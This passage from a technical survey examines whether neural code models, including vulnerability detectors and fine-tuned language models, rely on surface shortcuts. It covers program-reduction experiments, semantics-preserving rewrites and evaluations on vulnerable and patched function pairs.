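The paper's own network, TBCNN, scans the whole tree for patterns and reached 94.0%, but a classifier given only 44 counts reached 83.9%. A score in the eighties on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model's predictions depend on what programs do. The counts carry some information about the task, since a problem about matrices tends to need more loops than one about text. But rewriting a `for` loop as a `while` loop changes the counts without changing the program's behaviour.

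A second task was much harder for the baselines. Mou and colleagues tested whether a model could detect bubble sort, a slow sorting method that repeatedly swaps neighbouring items. Half of the programs contained it, so guessing would score 50%. A classifier using symbol counts and curved boundaries scored 62.3%, compared with 77.1% for one using small pieces of the tree and 89.1% for TBCNN. Many programs have nested loops and comparisons without sorting anything, so detecting bubble sort depends on how the parts fit together.

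TBCNN's advantage over the counts still does not show that it would pass the loop test, because it could rely on larger patterns in the tree that also change when `for` becomes `while`. One reason to expect some stability is that the vectors it starts from place `For` and `While` close together. Mou and colleagues did not rewrite any loops, so they did not measure the effect on its predictions.

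## Deleting tokens until the prediction changes

An experimenter who swaps `for` with `while` must first suspect that the keyword matters, but deletion requires no such guess. The experimenter removes as much of a program as possible while keeping the model's prediction the same, then looks at what is left. Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021) did this with four neural networks in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification* and could often remove most of the program.

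### Delta debugging

The method comes from software testing. When a long file crashes a web browser, delta debugging finds a short piece of the file that still crashes it. Rabin and colleagues put a prediction in place of the crash:

1. Split the program into two chunks.
2. Give the model each chunk alone. If one of them gets the original prediction, discard the rest and return to step 1 with that chunk.
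3. Otherwise, try deleting each chunk in turn. If the prediction holds, keep the deletion and continue with what is left.
4. If no deletion works, make the chunks half as long and try again.
5. Stop when the chunks are single tokens and none of them can go.

Suppose a model answers "sum" whenever a text contains both `total` and `for`, and its input is the eight tokens `total = 0 for price in prices :`. Leaving out some failed attempts, the procedure runs like this:

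| Attempt | Prediction | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the first half | "sum" | `total = 0 for` |
| Keep only `total =`, or only `0 for` | changes | `total = 0 for` |
| Delete `=` | "sum" | `total 0 for` |
| Delete `0` | "sum" | `total for` |
| Delete `total`, or delete `for` | changes | `total for` |

The resulting fragment is called 1-minimal, meaning that deleting any one of its tokens changes the prediction. The same program may have other 1-minimal fragments. If the model also answered "sum" whenever a program contained a plus sign, deleting tokens from a program with both cues would remove one of them, and the fragment would not show that the model uses the deleted cue.

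Something similar happened when code2vec, the network that suggests method names, correctly named a Java method `main`. Deleting whole grammatical units left `void f(String args) {}`, an empty method with the usual argument of `main`. Deleting single characters left a different fragment, with a call to something named `Main`. Either clue was enough for the network to predict `main`, so one fragment does not show everything the network uses.

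### Two networks and one misplaced variable

One of the tasks in the 2021 study is variable misuse. Someone has replaced a variable in a Python function with another one, and the network has to point to the wrong variable and to the one that belongs there. One such function, `modified_time`, takes a parameter called `name` and contains these two lines:

```python
file = open(self._path(mtime))
mtime = float(file.readlines()[2])
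```

The `mtime` in the first of these two lines should be `name`. Both lines are in a `try` block, which then closes the file. If an error occurs, an `except` block sets `mtime` to `None`, and the function ends by returning `mtime`. Python raises an error when `mtime` is used before it has a value, so the function always returns `None`.

Two networks found the bug and its repair. One was a recurrent network, which processes tokens in order, and the other was a Transformer, in which each token can draw directly on all the others. Delta debugging could delete anything except the variables, since any of them might be the answer. Rabin and colleagues print what was left for the recurrent network:

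```
self , name)
file(self._path(mtime)
mtime(file()
file
mtime
return mtime
```

And for the Transformer:

```
def modified_time(self , name)
file(self(mtime
mtime = file
file
mtime
mtime
```

Both fragments have lost `try`, `float`, `readlines`, `close` and `except`. All ten occurrences of the variables remain, but only because the procedure could not delete them. The recurrent network's fragment also contains `_path(mtime)`, an unlikely combination when `name` is nearby. The Transformer's fragment has `mtime = file` instead of `_path`, the remains of an assignment that comes too late.

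Because the fragments are 1-minimal, deleting `_path` from the first or the equals sign from the second would change the answer. Deleting `return` from the first would also change it, although `return` is unrelated to the bug.

Rabin and colleagues call both patterns shortcuts, though they grant that both are meaningful in real programs. The Transformer's case is debatable. Using a variable before assigning it is a property of the program's data flow, and a rule that detected it would still work if someone renamed every variable. But the fragment cannot show that the Transformer follows such a rule, since it may only be reacting to two occurrences of `mtime` in a row. A better test would be to move the assignment above the call in the full function and check whether the prediction changes.

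### How much of each program could go

The other task is to name a Java method from its body, which Rabin and colleagues tested with code2vec and code2seq. They started from correct predictions and reduced each program as far as it would go:

| Network | Task | Programs | Average length | Average share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | Method names | 1,000 | 76 tokens | 62.4% |
| code2seq | Method names | 1,000 | 76 tokens | 61.2% |
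| Recurrent network | Variable misuse | 2,000 | 82 tokens | 93.6% |
| Transformer | Variable misuse | 2,000 | 82 tokens | 89.4% |

The two tasks had different rules, so their percentages are hard to compare. For variable misuse, the percentages exclude the variables. For method names, the code had to parse as Java, so some brackets and other syntax had to stay. Half of the variable-misuse programs also had no bug, and a "no bug" prediction may be easy to preserve. With every token counted, the final programs were usually between a fifth and a half of their original length.

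The two variable-misuse networks therefore needed very little besides the variables. The experiment never removed or changed the variables' names, so it cannot show whether the networks needed those names.

On average, 64.8% of the program could be deleted without changing a wrong prediction, compared with 62.9% for a correct one, so a model's needing only a small fragment of the program was not a sign of a mistake.

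The fragments for method names are often easy to interpret. code2vec correctly named an Android method `onCreate`, and it gave the same answer for this remnant, with a probability of 0.79:

```java
d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}
```

The original method calls `super.onCreate`, the method of the same name in its parent class. A Java programmer would also take that call as strong evidence of the method's name. However, the model did not need the other evidence, such as the Android call that sets up the screen, and its prediction stayed the same even when `super` was shortened to `s`.

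All four networks are small by current standards, and none is a large language model.

### Checking whether the bug is still there

No method name is correct for a fragment like the one above, so code2vec's answer of `onCreate` is not an error. But when a model predicts a vulnerability, the experimenter can check whether the reduced code still contains it. *Incorporating Signal Awareness in Source Code Modeling* (Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) presents a measure based on this check and tests three kinds of network that classify C functions as vulnerable or safe.

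The usual measure, recall, is the share of vulnerable functions that the network detects. For signal-aware recall, the experimenters reduce each detected function until nothing more can go without changing the answer, then look for the original bug in what is left:

signal-aware recall = (detections with the bug still in the reduced code) / (all vulnerable functions)

Suppose a network detects 980 of 1,000 vulnerable functions, and the bug is still there in 440 of the reduced versions. Its recall is 98%, but its signal-aware recall is 44%, because it still flagged the other 540 functions as vulnerable after the bug had been deleted.

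The networks in the 2023 paper had recall in the high 90s and signal-aware recall below 50. When the group first reported signal-aware recall in 2020, the values were below 60.

The exact value depends heavily on how the experimenters look for the bug, as an example from Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection*, makes clear. A C function copies ten integers into `data`, which can overflow the memory set aside for it. After the reduction, this is what remains of the faulty line:

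```c
(data, source, 10 * sizeof(int));
```

The line originally began with `memcpy`, which does the copying. Without `memcpy` nothing overflows, but the network still classifies the code as vulnerable. A lenient check counts this as a success because most of the faulty line is still there. A stricter check uses Infer, which analyses code for bugs without running it, and counts it as a failure. For a graph network tested on Juliet, a collection of artificial examples, recall was 99.9%. Signal-aware recall was 48.4% with the lenient check included and 12.8% with Infer alone.

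The function's name, `CWE121_memcpy_81_bad`, may explain part of the gap because it ends in `bad`, Juliet's label for vulnerable examples. Suneja and colleagues replaced function names with placeholders for their other two networks but not for the graph network. Unless they removed such endings in some other way, the graph network could have used the name to classify the function as vulnerable.

### Keywords and confidence

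Each successful deletion in delta debugging also gives a new probability for the same prediction. In *Study of Distractors in Neural Models of Code*, Rabin, Hussain and colleagues (2023) recorded every deletion that raised or lowered this probability by at least 0.1, and called the deleted tokens distractors.

They tested seven networks on four tasks, with 1,000 programs each. The tasks were detecting vulnerabilities, naming methods, finding misused variables, and matching code to a search query. The share of programs with at least one such shift ranged from 46% for a recurrent vulnerability detector to 96% for the variable-misuse Transformer. In one Java method, deleting `throw` and `new` lowered code2seq's probability from 0.86 to 0.75. In another, deleting the variable `otherCast` and a dot raised the probability from 0.32 to 0.44.

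Control-flow keywords are prominent among the distractors. `if` and `return` are on the lists of the most common distractors for all four tasks, `for` is on two of the lists, and `while` is only on the one for vulnerability detection in artificial C programs. That list includes all 16 tokens that ever caused a large shift on those programs, so `while` may be on it even if it rarely caused one.

These results show that keywords can affect the networks' confidence, but they are weak evidence that keywords act as shortcuts. The lists also include semicolons, equals signs and the digit 0. They rank tokens by how many large shifts each was involved in, so a token that occurs in nearly every program, such as `return`, has many more chances to be counted than a rare one. Delta debugging also often deletes several tokens together, so a token with no effect of its own can get onto the list because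 of its neighbours.

If deleting `while` reliably makes a model less confident, the model could be relying on the word itself or on the program's control flow. The deletion destroys the loop, so even a model that followed control flow perfectly should become less confident. Rewriting the `while` loop as an equivalent `for` loop would separate the two explanations, because it removes the word but keeps the program's behavior.

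### Predictions on broken code

The main objection to all these experiments is that the reduced programs are unlike anything in the networks' training data. The `mtime` fragments are not valid Python. A network has to give some answer to any input, so its answer to broken code may be weak evidence of how it handles complete functions. The search makes this worse because it tries about 240 to 350 versions of each program on average and keeps those for which the answer happens to stay the same. A later paper, *Extracting Label-specific Key Input Features for Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, 2022), criticises plain delta debugging for producing many "invalid and unnatural programs". Only about 10% of its attempts followed Java's grammar.

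This problem is more serious when a model has fewer possible outputs. A method-naming network chooses from a huge vocabulary, so it is unlikely to predict `onCreate` for a scrap of code by accident. A vulnerability detector has only two possible outputs, and if it happened to label every strange input vulnerable, its signal-aware recall would be close to zero, even if it relied on the real bug in complete functions.

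*Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, Hussain and Alipour, 2022) uses a tool called Perses to ensure that every version of the program it tries can be parsed. Perses works on the program's syntax tree and deletes whole branches, such as a statement or an argument, only where the grammar allows it. It goes over the tree repeatedly, since one deletion may make another possible, and stops when no branch can be deleted without changing the prediction.

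Even with this restriction, Perses removed 20% more tokens on average than plain delta debugging, which suggests that the small fragments did not depend on the code being broken. Perses also needed only about five successful deletions per program, compared with about 20 for plain delta debugging, which needed more than 50 for long programs.

The Perses fragments changed the evidence about keywords. For each of two networks and ten common method names, Rabin and colleagues listed the tokens that occurred in at least half of the fragments. `if` was on six of the 20 lists with plain delta debugging and on none with Perses. The likely reason is that deleting `if` alone leaves ungrammatical Java, so delta debugging often had to keep it whether or not the prediction depended on it. The number of lists with `return` rose from one to four.

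The best reply to the objection is a test on complete programs, in which Rabin and colleagues took the original methods and renamed one variable at a time to `var`. With code2seq, renaming a variable that was on the Perses lists changed the prediction in 80 of 211 cases, or 38%. Across all variables, renaming changed it in 93 of 658 cases, which leaves 13 of 447, or about 3%, for variables not on the lists. The same calculation for code2vec gives 18% for listed variables and 7% for the others. So the fragments did identify names that affect predictions on ordinary code, although renaming even a listed variable usually left the prediction unchanged.

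This reply is limited because Rabin and colleagues used Perses only for method names, with code2vec and code2seq, and those networks had already required code that parses in 2021. The variable-misuse networks, which allowed the largest reductions on the most badly broken code, have not been checked this way. Code can also follow the grammar without being natural. For example, `void f(String args) {}` is valid Java but unlikely to appear in a real project.

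An experiment in Suneja and colleagues' 2021 paper bears on the two-answer problem. They used delta debugging to make simpler versions of the training programs, kept those that compiled, and labelled each one according to whether it still contained the bug. Adding these programs to the training set raised the graph network's signal-aware recall on Juliet from 12.8% to 61.8% under the strict check, while its ordinary recall stayed near 100%. Adding ordinary programs instead had no effect.

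They take this as a sign that the network had learned to base its predictions on the bug. That may be true, but the extra training also taught it to classify small remnants of programs, which is what the measure tests, so some of the gain could come from familiarity with such inputs. On D2A, a set of functions from real projects such as OpenSSL, the ratio of signal-aware recall to recall improved by only 13%. Rewriting vulnerable code without changing its behaviour avoids this ambiguity, since the detector receives a complete function and the right answer is known.

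## Rewriting code to test vulnerability detectors

LineVul, a neural network that looks for vulnerabilities in C code, correctly flags a C function, once in the PHP engine, that converted an array value to a floating-point number without checking its type. But *Broken Promises* (Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) found that the line LineVul identified as the cause was the declaration `float matrix[3][3]` with its nine zeros, which has nothing to do with the bug.

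The tokens with the most weight in that line were `float`, `{{` and `}}`. In the training data, they occur together 198 times in vulnerable functions and 67 times in clean ones, even though clean functions are much more common. The full dataset, Big-Vul, has 26,635 vulnerable functions and 352,606 clean ones. If the training data has the same mix, the three tokens occur together about 39 times as often in vulnerable functions as in clean ones, relative to the number of each.

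Imgrund and colleagues then rewrote the function's matrix sizes as `3 & 0xF`, which still equals 3, put the zeros in octal notation and moved some line breaks. LineVul now classified the function as clean, although the unchecked conversion was still there. This test keeps the bug and changes the code around it, whereas signal-aware recall removes the bug and checks whether the detector stops flagging the code.

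In the printed rewrite, the zeros appear as `0o0`, which C compilers of 2023 did not accept (`00` would have been fine). If the rewriting tool did this throughout, some of the most heavily altered test functions were not valid C. *Beyond True or False* (2026) uses a more careful method to test whether a model's explanation of a flaw survives 26 kinds of rewriting. Two of its authors marked the lines that cause each flaw and kept them fixed, and the study used artificial programs that a compiler can check automatically.

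### Averaging over the rewritten versions

A small causal diagram explains how the matrix could matter. The code, X, gives rise to causal features C, such as the unchecked conversion, and also to artifacts A, such as layout and names. Both feed the network's internal representation R, which determines the prediction Y:

X → C → R → Y

X → A → R → Y

C and A come from the same code, so they can go together in the data even if neither affects the other. A test on ordinary functions then measures their joint effect. Causal inference has a standard way to separate them, which is to average over the artifacts:

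P(Y | do(C)) = Σₐ P(Y | C, A = a) × P(a)

Here do(C) means that an experimenter sets the causal features instead of observing them. Each a is one possible form of the artifacts, and P(a) is how common that form is overall, regardless of whether the code is vulnerable. Nobody can list every layout and naming scheme, so Imgrund and colleagues use a few automatic rewriting procedures and treat the output of each as one value of a.

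They call the relative change in accuracy the confounding effect:

c = (weighted average accuracy on the rewritten versions − original accuracy) / original accuracy

Suppose a detector classifies 90% of the original functions correctly. Its accuracy falls to 70% after a change of style, 60% after a change of control flow and 50% after renaming. With respective weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average accuracy on the rewritten functions is 35 + 18 + 10 = 63%, so c = (63 − 90) / 90 = −0.30, a drop of 30% relative to the original accuracy.

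A bad detector can also have a c of zero. One that calls every function clean would score zero, as does the rule that always answers "sum".

### A formatter is enough

Imgrund and colleagues suspected three sources of artifacts, namely coding style, control flow and naming. They tested them with three groups of rewrites:

- Restyling runs the code through an automatic formatter, using the published house styles of Chromium, Google, LLVM and Mozilla.
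- "Uglification" also removes comments and replaces each variable name with twelve random letters.
- Obfuscation renames functions as well as variables, removes comments, inserts unneeded statements and function definitions, and writes numbers in other notations.

The groups overlap, so only restyling isolates a single cue.

Two of the five detectors, LineVul and CodeT5+, are Transformers pre-trained on large amounts of text or code, with 220 to 250 million parameters each. ReVeal and CGIN are much smaller networks that receive a graph of the program instead of its text. StackLSTM is a recurrent network with an extra memory. The scores below are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of vulnerable functions flagged and the share of clean functions passed, so guessing scores 50%.

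| Detector | Original | Four house styles | Uglified | Obfuscated | Obfuscated, then formatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineVul | 93.1% | 57.7–59.0% | 50.4% | 52.1% | 40.6% |
| CodeT5+ | 94.6% | 59.0–59.2% | 50.7% | 53.6% | 37.1% |
| ReVeal | 63.6% | 63.4–63.6% | 62.3% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| CGIN | 61.6% | 60.4–63.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% |
| StackLSTM | 62.8% | 62.8% | 61.0% | 50.7% | 50.7% |

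Restyling changes spaces and line breaks, which do not affect a C function's behaviour, but it lowered both Transformers' scores by about 35 percentage points. They then scored below networks with a few hundred thousand parameters, so much of their lead on the original test must have come from layout.

The abstract of *Broken Promises* reports losses of up to 30%, but the detailed results show larger ones. Averaged over the artifacts, accuracy was 59.1% for CodeT5+ and 58.7% for LineVul, both about 37% below the original scores.

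The uglified scores are harder to interpret. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that removing names also removes some useful information, so a detector that does worse without names has not necessarily used a shortcut.

The 37.1% for CodeT5+ is very odd because balanced accuracy below 50% means the detector flags clean functions more often than vulnerable ones, here by 26 percentage points. As with the thousand loops, systematic wrong answers are stronger evidence of a misleading cue than a fall to chance. But neither formatting nor obfuscation alone had this effect, and *Broken Promises* does not identify the cue.

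Imgrund and colleagues also tested whether the detectors identified the vulnerable line. On the original code, LineVul's top-ranked line was correct 40% of the time, compared with 27% for a random choice. After restyling, LineVul's accuracy fell slightly, to between 36% and 39%, while CodeT5+'s rose from 39% to between 41% and 45%. The researchers interpret the rise as a sign that the network attends to the right code but misclassifies it.

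That reading depends on a doubtful measure. For the Transformers, the researchers ranked lines by first-layer attention, which is how strongly the first layer draws on each token. Three versions of CodeT5+, trained on differently prepared code, had identical scores for their top-ranked lines on every style, although their answers about whole functions differed greatly. First-layer attention may therefore reflect little of what a detector learned from the vulnerability data. The same doubt applies to the PHP example, where attention is the only evidence that LineVul's answer depended on the matrix in particular.

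### Graphs, tokens and a house style

One remedy is to give the network a graph of the program. ReVeal's graph leaves out the code's layout, so its stability under restyling comes from the input rather than from anything the model learned. ReVeal beat the ordinary Transformers by about five points on restyled code, but its performance fell to chance on obfuscated code.

CGIN goes further by learning to split each graph into a causal part and a trivial part. Its training has three goals:

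1. Predict the label correctly from the causal part.
2. Make the prediction from the trivial part as uninformative as possible, with equal probabilities for "vulnerable" and "clean".
3. Still predict the label correctly after combining the causal part with a trivial part from some other function.

The third goal makes averaging over artifacts part of training. CGIN's accuracy on the obfuscated versions was 55% to 59%, higher than ReVeal's but only slightly better than guessing.

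The other two remedies keep the Transformer and change its text. Pre-tokenizing splits the code into tokens and puts single spaces between them, which discards line breaks and indentation. Normalizing puts all the training functions into one house style. For LineVul, the results were:

| Training code | Original test | House styles, average | Uglified | Averaged over artifacts | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
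| Original | 93.1% | 58.5% | 50.4% | 58.7% | 50% |
| Pre-tokenized | 65.2% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 65.0% | 55% |
| Normalized | 83.6% | 68.2% | 55.8% | 67.5% | 64% |

The second dataset has vulnerabilities from Chromium and Debian and shares no functions with the training set. Ordinary LineVul did no better than chance on it, so the tests with rewritten code had correctly predicted a failure on real code. Normalizing improved the score by 14 points.

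CodeT5+ benefited less. Normalizing raised its average over the artifacts from 59.1% to 65.4%, but pre-tokenizing raised it only to 59.8%. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that pre-tokenized code looks too different from the code the network was pre-trained on.

Normalizing did not remove the layout problem, however. The normalized LineVul still lost about 15 points on restyled test functions. The researchers attribute the remaining loss to artifacts that normalizing cannot reach, but restyling changes only layout, which normalizing was supposed to equalize. A formatter leaves some of a programmer's choices unchanged, so the training code may have kept some of the original programmers' habits.

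### Can a language model supply the weights?

The averaging formula requires an estimate of how common each kind of artifact is in real code. Imgrund and colleagues estimated this by using a generative language model to score how predictable each rewritten version was, and they gave more predictable versions more weight. They averaged the log-probability over the tokens because multiplying thousands of small probabilities is numerically impractical.

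This choice greatly affects the weights. For a function of 100 tokens whose average log-probability is −1.0 in one style and −1.2 in another, the averaged scores give weights in the ratio e^0.2, or about 55% to 45%. Using the probabilities of the whole texts would give a ratio of e^20, or about 485 million to one, so the first style would get practically all the weight.

Neither figure measures the share of programmers who write in that style. Text can be predictable to a language model because the model memorized the file or because the function is repetitive. A random twelve-letter name is hard to predict the first time, but the model can easily copy it after that, so an uglified function with few variables might score quite well even though nobody names variables this way.

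*Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models* (Palacio, Velasco and colleagues, 2023) recommends trying to refute any causal estimate, for example with a placebo that should have no effect. *Broken Promises* reports no such test of its weights, but its published scores allow a simple one, and the main finding holds. If all nine rewritten versions get equal weight, the loss is 43% for both LineVul and CodeT5+, compared with 7% for ReVeal and StackLSTM and 3% for CGIN. No set of weights on these nine versions could bring either Transformer's loss below 36%, because neither scored above 59.2% on any of them.

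The ranking of the remedies depends on the weights. With equal weights, the pre-tokenized LineVul averages 62.8% and the normalized one 61.0%, the reverse of the published order. The normalized version comes out ahead only if the four house styles get about two thirds of the weight. That much weight is probably justified, since real code looks much more like a house style than like obfuscated code, and the normalized version also did better on the Chromium and Debian functions. But that is one dataset, and it supports favouring ordinary code more than it supports the language model's particular weights.

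ReVeal's average of 64.2% is also puzzling, because the model never scored above 63.6% on any version, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest component. Most likely, Imgrund and colleagues averaged the predicted probabilities for each function before scoring the result. Pooled predictions can score higher than any individual set. The figure is therefore not quite the average accuracy that the formula for c requires.

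### Names that identify the project

Layout can predict whether a function is labeled vulnerable because it can reveal which project the function came from. Many projects format their code automatically, each in its own style, and some projects contribute more vulnerable functions than others. Names can also predict the label by revealing the project.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in *Unveiling Project-Specific Bias in Neural Code Models*, which first appeared in January 2022. They tested models on code from the same projects as the training data and on code from projects the models had never seen. The models did well within projects but often struggled across them. This pattern fits Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut as a rule that works until the source of the data changes.

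*DiverseVul* (2023) found a similar gap for vulnerability detectors. Training on more data from one source improved scores on test data from that source, but the detectors still generalized poorly to unseen projects. Adding the DiverseVul dataset to earlier training data improved performance on unseen projects for every model except NatGen.

To find out which tokens might be responsible, Li and colleagues introduced a measure called Cond-Idf. It quantifies how closely a token is related to a label and how specific the token is to particular projects. The first part is a conditional probability, the chance of the label given the token. The second is inverse document frequency, a quantity from text search that is high for words found in few documents, or here in few projects. In its simplest form, such a measure would multiply the two:

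score = P(label | token) × log₂(number of projects / number of projects with the token)

Suppose that, in a collection of 100 projects, the name fragments `is` and `acct` each accompany a true-or-false variable 90% of the time. `is` occurs in 80 of the projects, so its score is 0.9 × log₂(100/80) ≈ 0.29. `acct` occurs in only two, so its score is 0.9 × log₂(100/2) ≈ 5.1. Pointwise mutual information would be the same for both if they were equally frequent in the code. Counting projects distinguishes them, which matters because a rule based on `acct` will be useless in nearly every new project.

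Like the 0.85 bits for `total`, a high score means only that a cue is available, so Li and colleagues also compared the scores with the models' behavior and found a strong correlation. They take this as a sign that models tend to rely on spurious cues unless training discourages it.

This comes closer than a word count to showing that the model uses particular tokens, but a correlation still does not prove that a particular token decided a particular answer. A more direct test would be to rename the variables that contain a high-scoring fragment and check whether the answer changes.

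Li and colleagues also propose a regularizer, an extra training term that penalizes unwanted behaviour. It uses logical relations among training examples to steer the model away from project-specific cues. On two program-analysis tasks, it improved accuracy across projects and resistance to deliberately misleading edits. Accuracy within projects did not fall, so the model did not need to rely on those cues to score well there.

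### Later detectors

*Broken Promises* and the project-bias study used networks from 2023 or earlier, which are tiny by the standards of December 2026. According to most of the published work on newer models, the same weaknesses persist, at least in part.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) lists six studies in which renaming, reordering or reformatting lowered performance. *SoK* (2025), which tested six large language models and one smaller Transformer, comes closest to a replication. Renaming and fake sanitization (code that looks like a safety measure but does not make the function safe) worked against all seven models. The smaller Transformer did best on unaltered code, but accuracy on unaltered code was a poor predictor of how well a model would withstand the edits.

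*How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) confirms the cross-project result that fine-tuned detectors do worse on unfamiliar code, and finds the same failure when the programming language changes. It attributes the failure to memorized surface cues. To test this, it changes the code's representation only after training, which removes surface detail without letting the model adapt.

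Most exceptions involve UniXcoder, a model pre-trained on code. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) applied four rewrites to every test function: it negated conditions, split compound conditions, exchanged loop types and reversed comparisons. Several models lost accuracy, but UniXcoder lost only 0.1% on average. This is good evidence that it does not depend on how a condition or loop is written. None of the four rewrites renames identifiers or reformats the code, though, and reformatting was what hurt LineVul most.

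UniXcoder also did well on new data after *Data and Context Matter* trained it on cleaner and more varied examples with a longer context of 1,024 tokens. According to *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), its performance fell by only 4% to 6% on datasets it had never seen. LineVul's balanced accuracy had fallen from 93% to 50%. The two drops are not directly comparable because the measures and datasets differ, but a detector's performance evidently need not collapse on new data.

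*LLMxCPG* (2025) applies the graph remedy to large language models, guiding one with a graph of the program's structure, control flow and data dependencies. Its robustness tests include replacing parameter names with random tokens. On one dataset, FormAI, its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of vulnerable functions found, rose by 2.10% after the rewrites. This rise is not necessarily a good sign, because a model that relies on misleading surface cues will improve if a rewrite happens to remove them. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026) describes earlier work in which obfuscation helped detection in some cases, depending on which surface cues it altered.

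Training on written explanations may also help. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) found that models such as Qwen3-8B and deepseek-llm-7b-chat overfit to surface patterns when fine-tuned on labels alone. Models that were also trained to write out their reasoning were more stable, and their F1 fell by no more than 1.12 percentage points in most cases.

Recent models also seem to read individual functions well. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that the language models it studied made almost no errors about local program structure. Their mistakes were in judging whether the code was dangerous. A model can follow every line of a function correctly and still judge it safe because of a reassuring name. Rewriting the text around a bug cannot show whether the model would notice if someone fixed the bug.

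## Telling vulnerable code from its patched version

The C function `validGlxScreen`, one of the examples in *VISION*, takes a screen number and looks it up in an array. It first rejects numbers that are too high:

```c
if (screen >= screenInfo.numScreens)
```

A negative number passes this check, so a caller can make the program read memory outside the array. One more condition fixes the flaw:

```c
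if (screen < 0 || screen >= screenInfo.numScreens)
```

A detector should label a function vulnerable before the patch and safe after it, even though the two versions share nearly all their text. Security patches are therefore a large source of edits that change what a program does. They test whether the detector's answer changes when it should, which is the half of the two-sided test that harmless rewriting leaves out.

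### Early tests and bad labels

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, built VulnPatchPairs, a dataset that pairs vulnerable code with its patched version. They trained six kinds of detector on standard data, and the detectors did not generalize to the pairs. They also used 11 meaning-preserving changes, applying one to the training programs and a different one to the test programs. A detector trained on renamed code may learn only to ignore renaming, and testing it with a different change exposes this.

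However, many of the labels in VulnPatchPairs are wrong. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) examined 50 functions labelled vulnerable in the dataset and confirmed only 36% of them. When a commit (a set of changes that a developer saves together) fixes a vulnerability, the usual method labels the old version of every function changed in that commit as vulnerable, including functions that the developer only tidied up. Ding and colleagues cite earlier work that found 25% of labels to be correct in Big-Vul, the source of LineVul's training data in the previous section.

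Ding and colleagues' own dataset, PrimeVul, has stricter rules, including one that labels a function vulnerable only if the fixing commit changed no other function. Between 86% and 92% of the resulting labels were correct. They also removed duplicates and tested models on newer code than the models were trained on. StarCoder2, a model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 68.26% on Big-Vul and 3.09% on PrimeVul. Shortcuts may not explain all of that drop, because the two datasets differ in many ways, including how rare vulnerable functions are. PrimeVul also provides a more specific test by pairing vulnerable functions with their patched versions. GPT-4 did no better than random guessing on these pairs, even when prompted to reason step by step. Newer work still uses the pairs. For example, *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) takes 5,480 of them.

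### Two kinds of safe code

In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues ask whether fine-tuning teaches a model to find flaws or only to recognize the sort of code that tends to have them. Their evaluation framework, TrapEval, merges PrimeVul with two other collections, DiverseVul and CVEFixes, and arranges the functions in two datasets:

- V2P contains vulnerable functions and their patched versions.
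- V2N contains the same vulnerable functions and unrelated normal ones.

Each dataset has 24,747 vulnerable functions and 19,418 safe ones. Only the safe functions differ between them, so a detector that finds the actual flaws should do well on both.

The five models have 7 to 8 billion parameters each. Three are general models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and deepseek-llm-7b-chat), and two are specialized for code (Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and deepseek-coder-6.7b-instruct). Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each model twice on each dataset, once to give only a verdict and once to write out its reasoning as well. GPT-5.4 wrote the example explanations for the second kind of training, from a prompt that included the correct label, the type of flaw and the developer's commit message.

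These are averages over the five models. The last column is the share of vulnerable functions flagged minus the share of safe functions flagged, calculated before rounding. Random guessing would give zero, whatever share of functions it flagged.

| Trained on | Tested on | Written reasoning | F1 | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2N | V2N | No | 82.3% | 83.4% | 24.7% | 58.7 |
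| V2N | V2N | Yes | 64.9% | 58.2% | 25.6% | 32.6 |
| V2N | V2P | No | 72.6% | 97.3% | 94.6% | 2.7 |
| V2N | V2P | Yes | 59.4% | 60.4% | 55.8% | 4.5 |
| V2P | V2P | No | 65.0% | 70.5% | 61.0% | 9.5 |
| V2P | V2P | Yes | 55.8% | 52.4% | 46.9% | 5.5 |

Without written reasoning, the models trained on V2N could distinguish vulnerable functions from unrelated code fairly well, but they also flagged about 95% of the patched functions as vulnerable. Their F1 on V2P was 72.6%, which is no better than always answering "vulnerable". That would give an F1 of about 73%, because about 57% of the functions in that test set are vulnerable.

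The 95% figure is probably too high an estimate for new code. V2N and V2P contain the same vulnerable functions, so a model trained on V2N should find about the same share of them in either test. Instead, the share rises from 83% in the V2N test to 97% in the V2P test. The most likely reason is that Huang and colleagues split each dataset into training and test sets separately, so many of the vulnerable functions in the V2P test had already appeared in V2N training. A model that had memorized those functions as vulnerable would also flag their nearly identical patched versions.

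Models trained and tested on V2P do not have this problem, but they still flagged 61% of the patched functions. Incorrect labels cannot fully explain this result. Ding and colleagues put the share of correct labels at 60% for DiverseVul and about 52% for CVEFixes. If 60% of the labels in V2P are correct, a perfect detector would flag 60% of the functions labelled vulnerable and none of the patched ones, a difference of 60 percentage points, compared with 9.5 for the models tested.

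The bad labels also make the good scores on V2N look suspicious. Suppose 70% of the functions labelled vulnerable really are. The models flagged 83% of the functions with that label, so even if they caught every real flaw, they must have flagged at least 13 of every 30 mislabelled functions, or about 43%. They flagged only 25% of the unrelated normal functions. Something other than a flaw must have made them flag the mislabelled functions more often, perhaps a resemblance to the kind of code that security commits tend to change.

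### Does written reasoning help?

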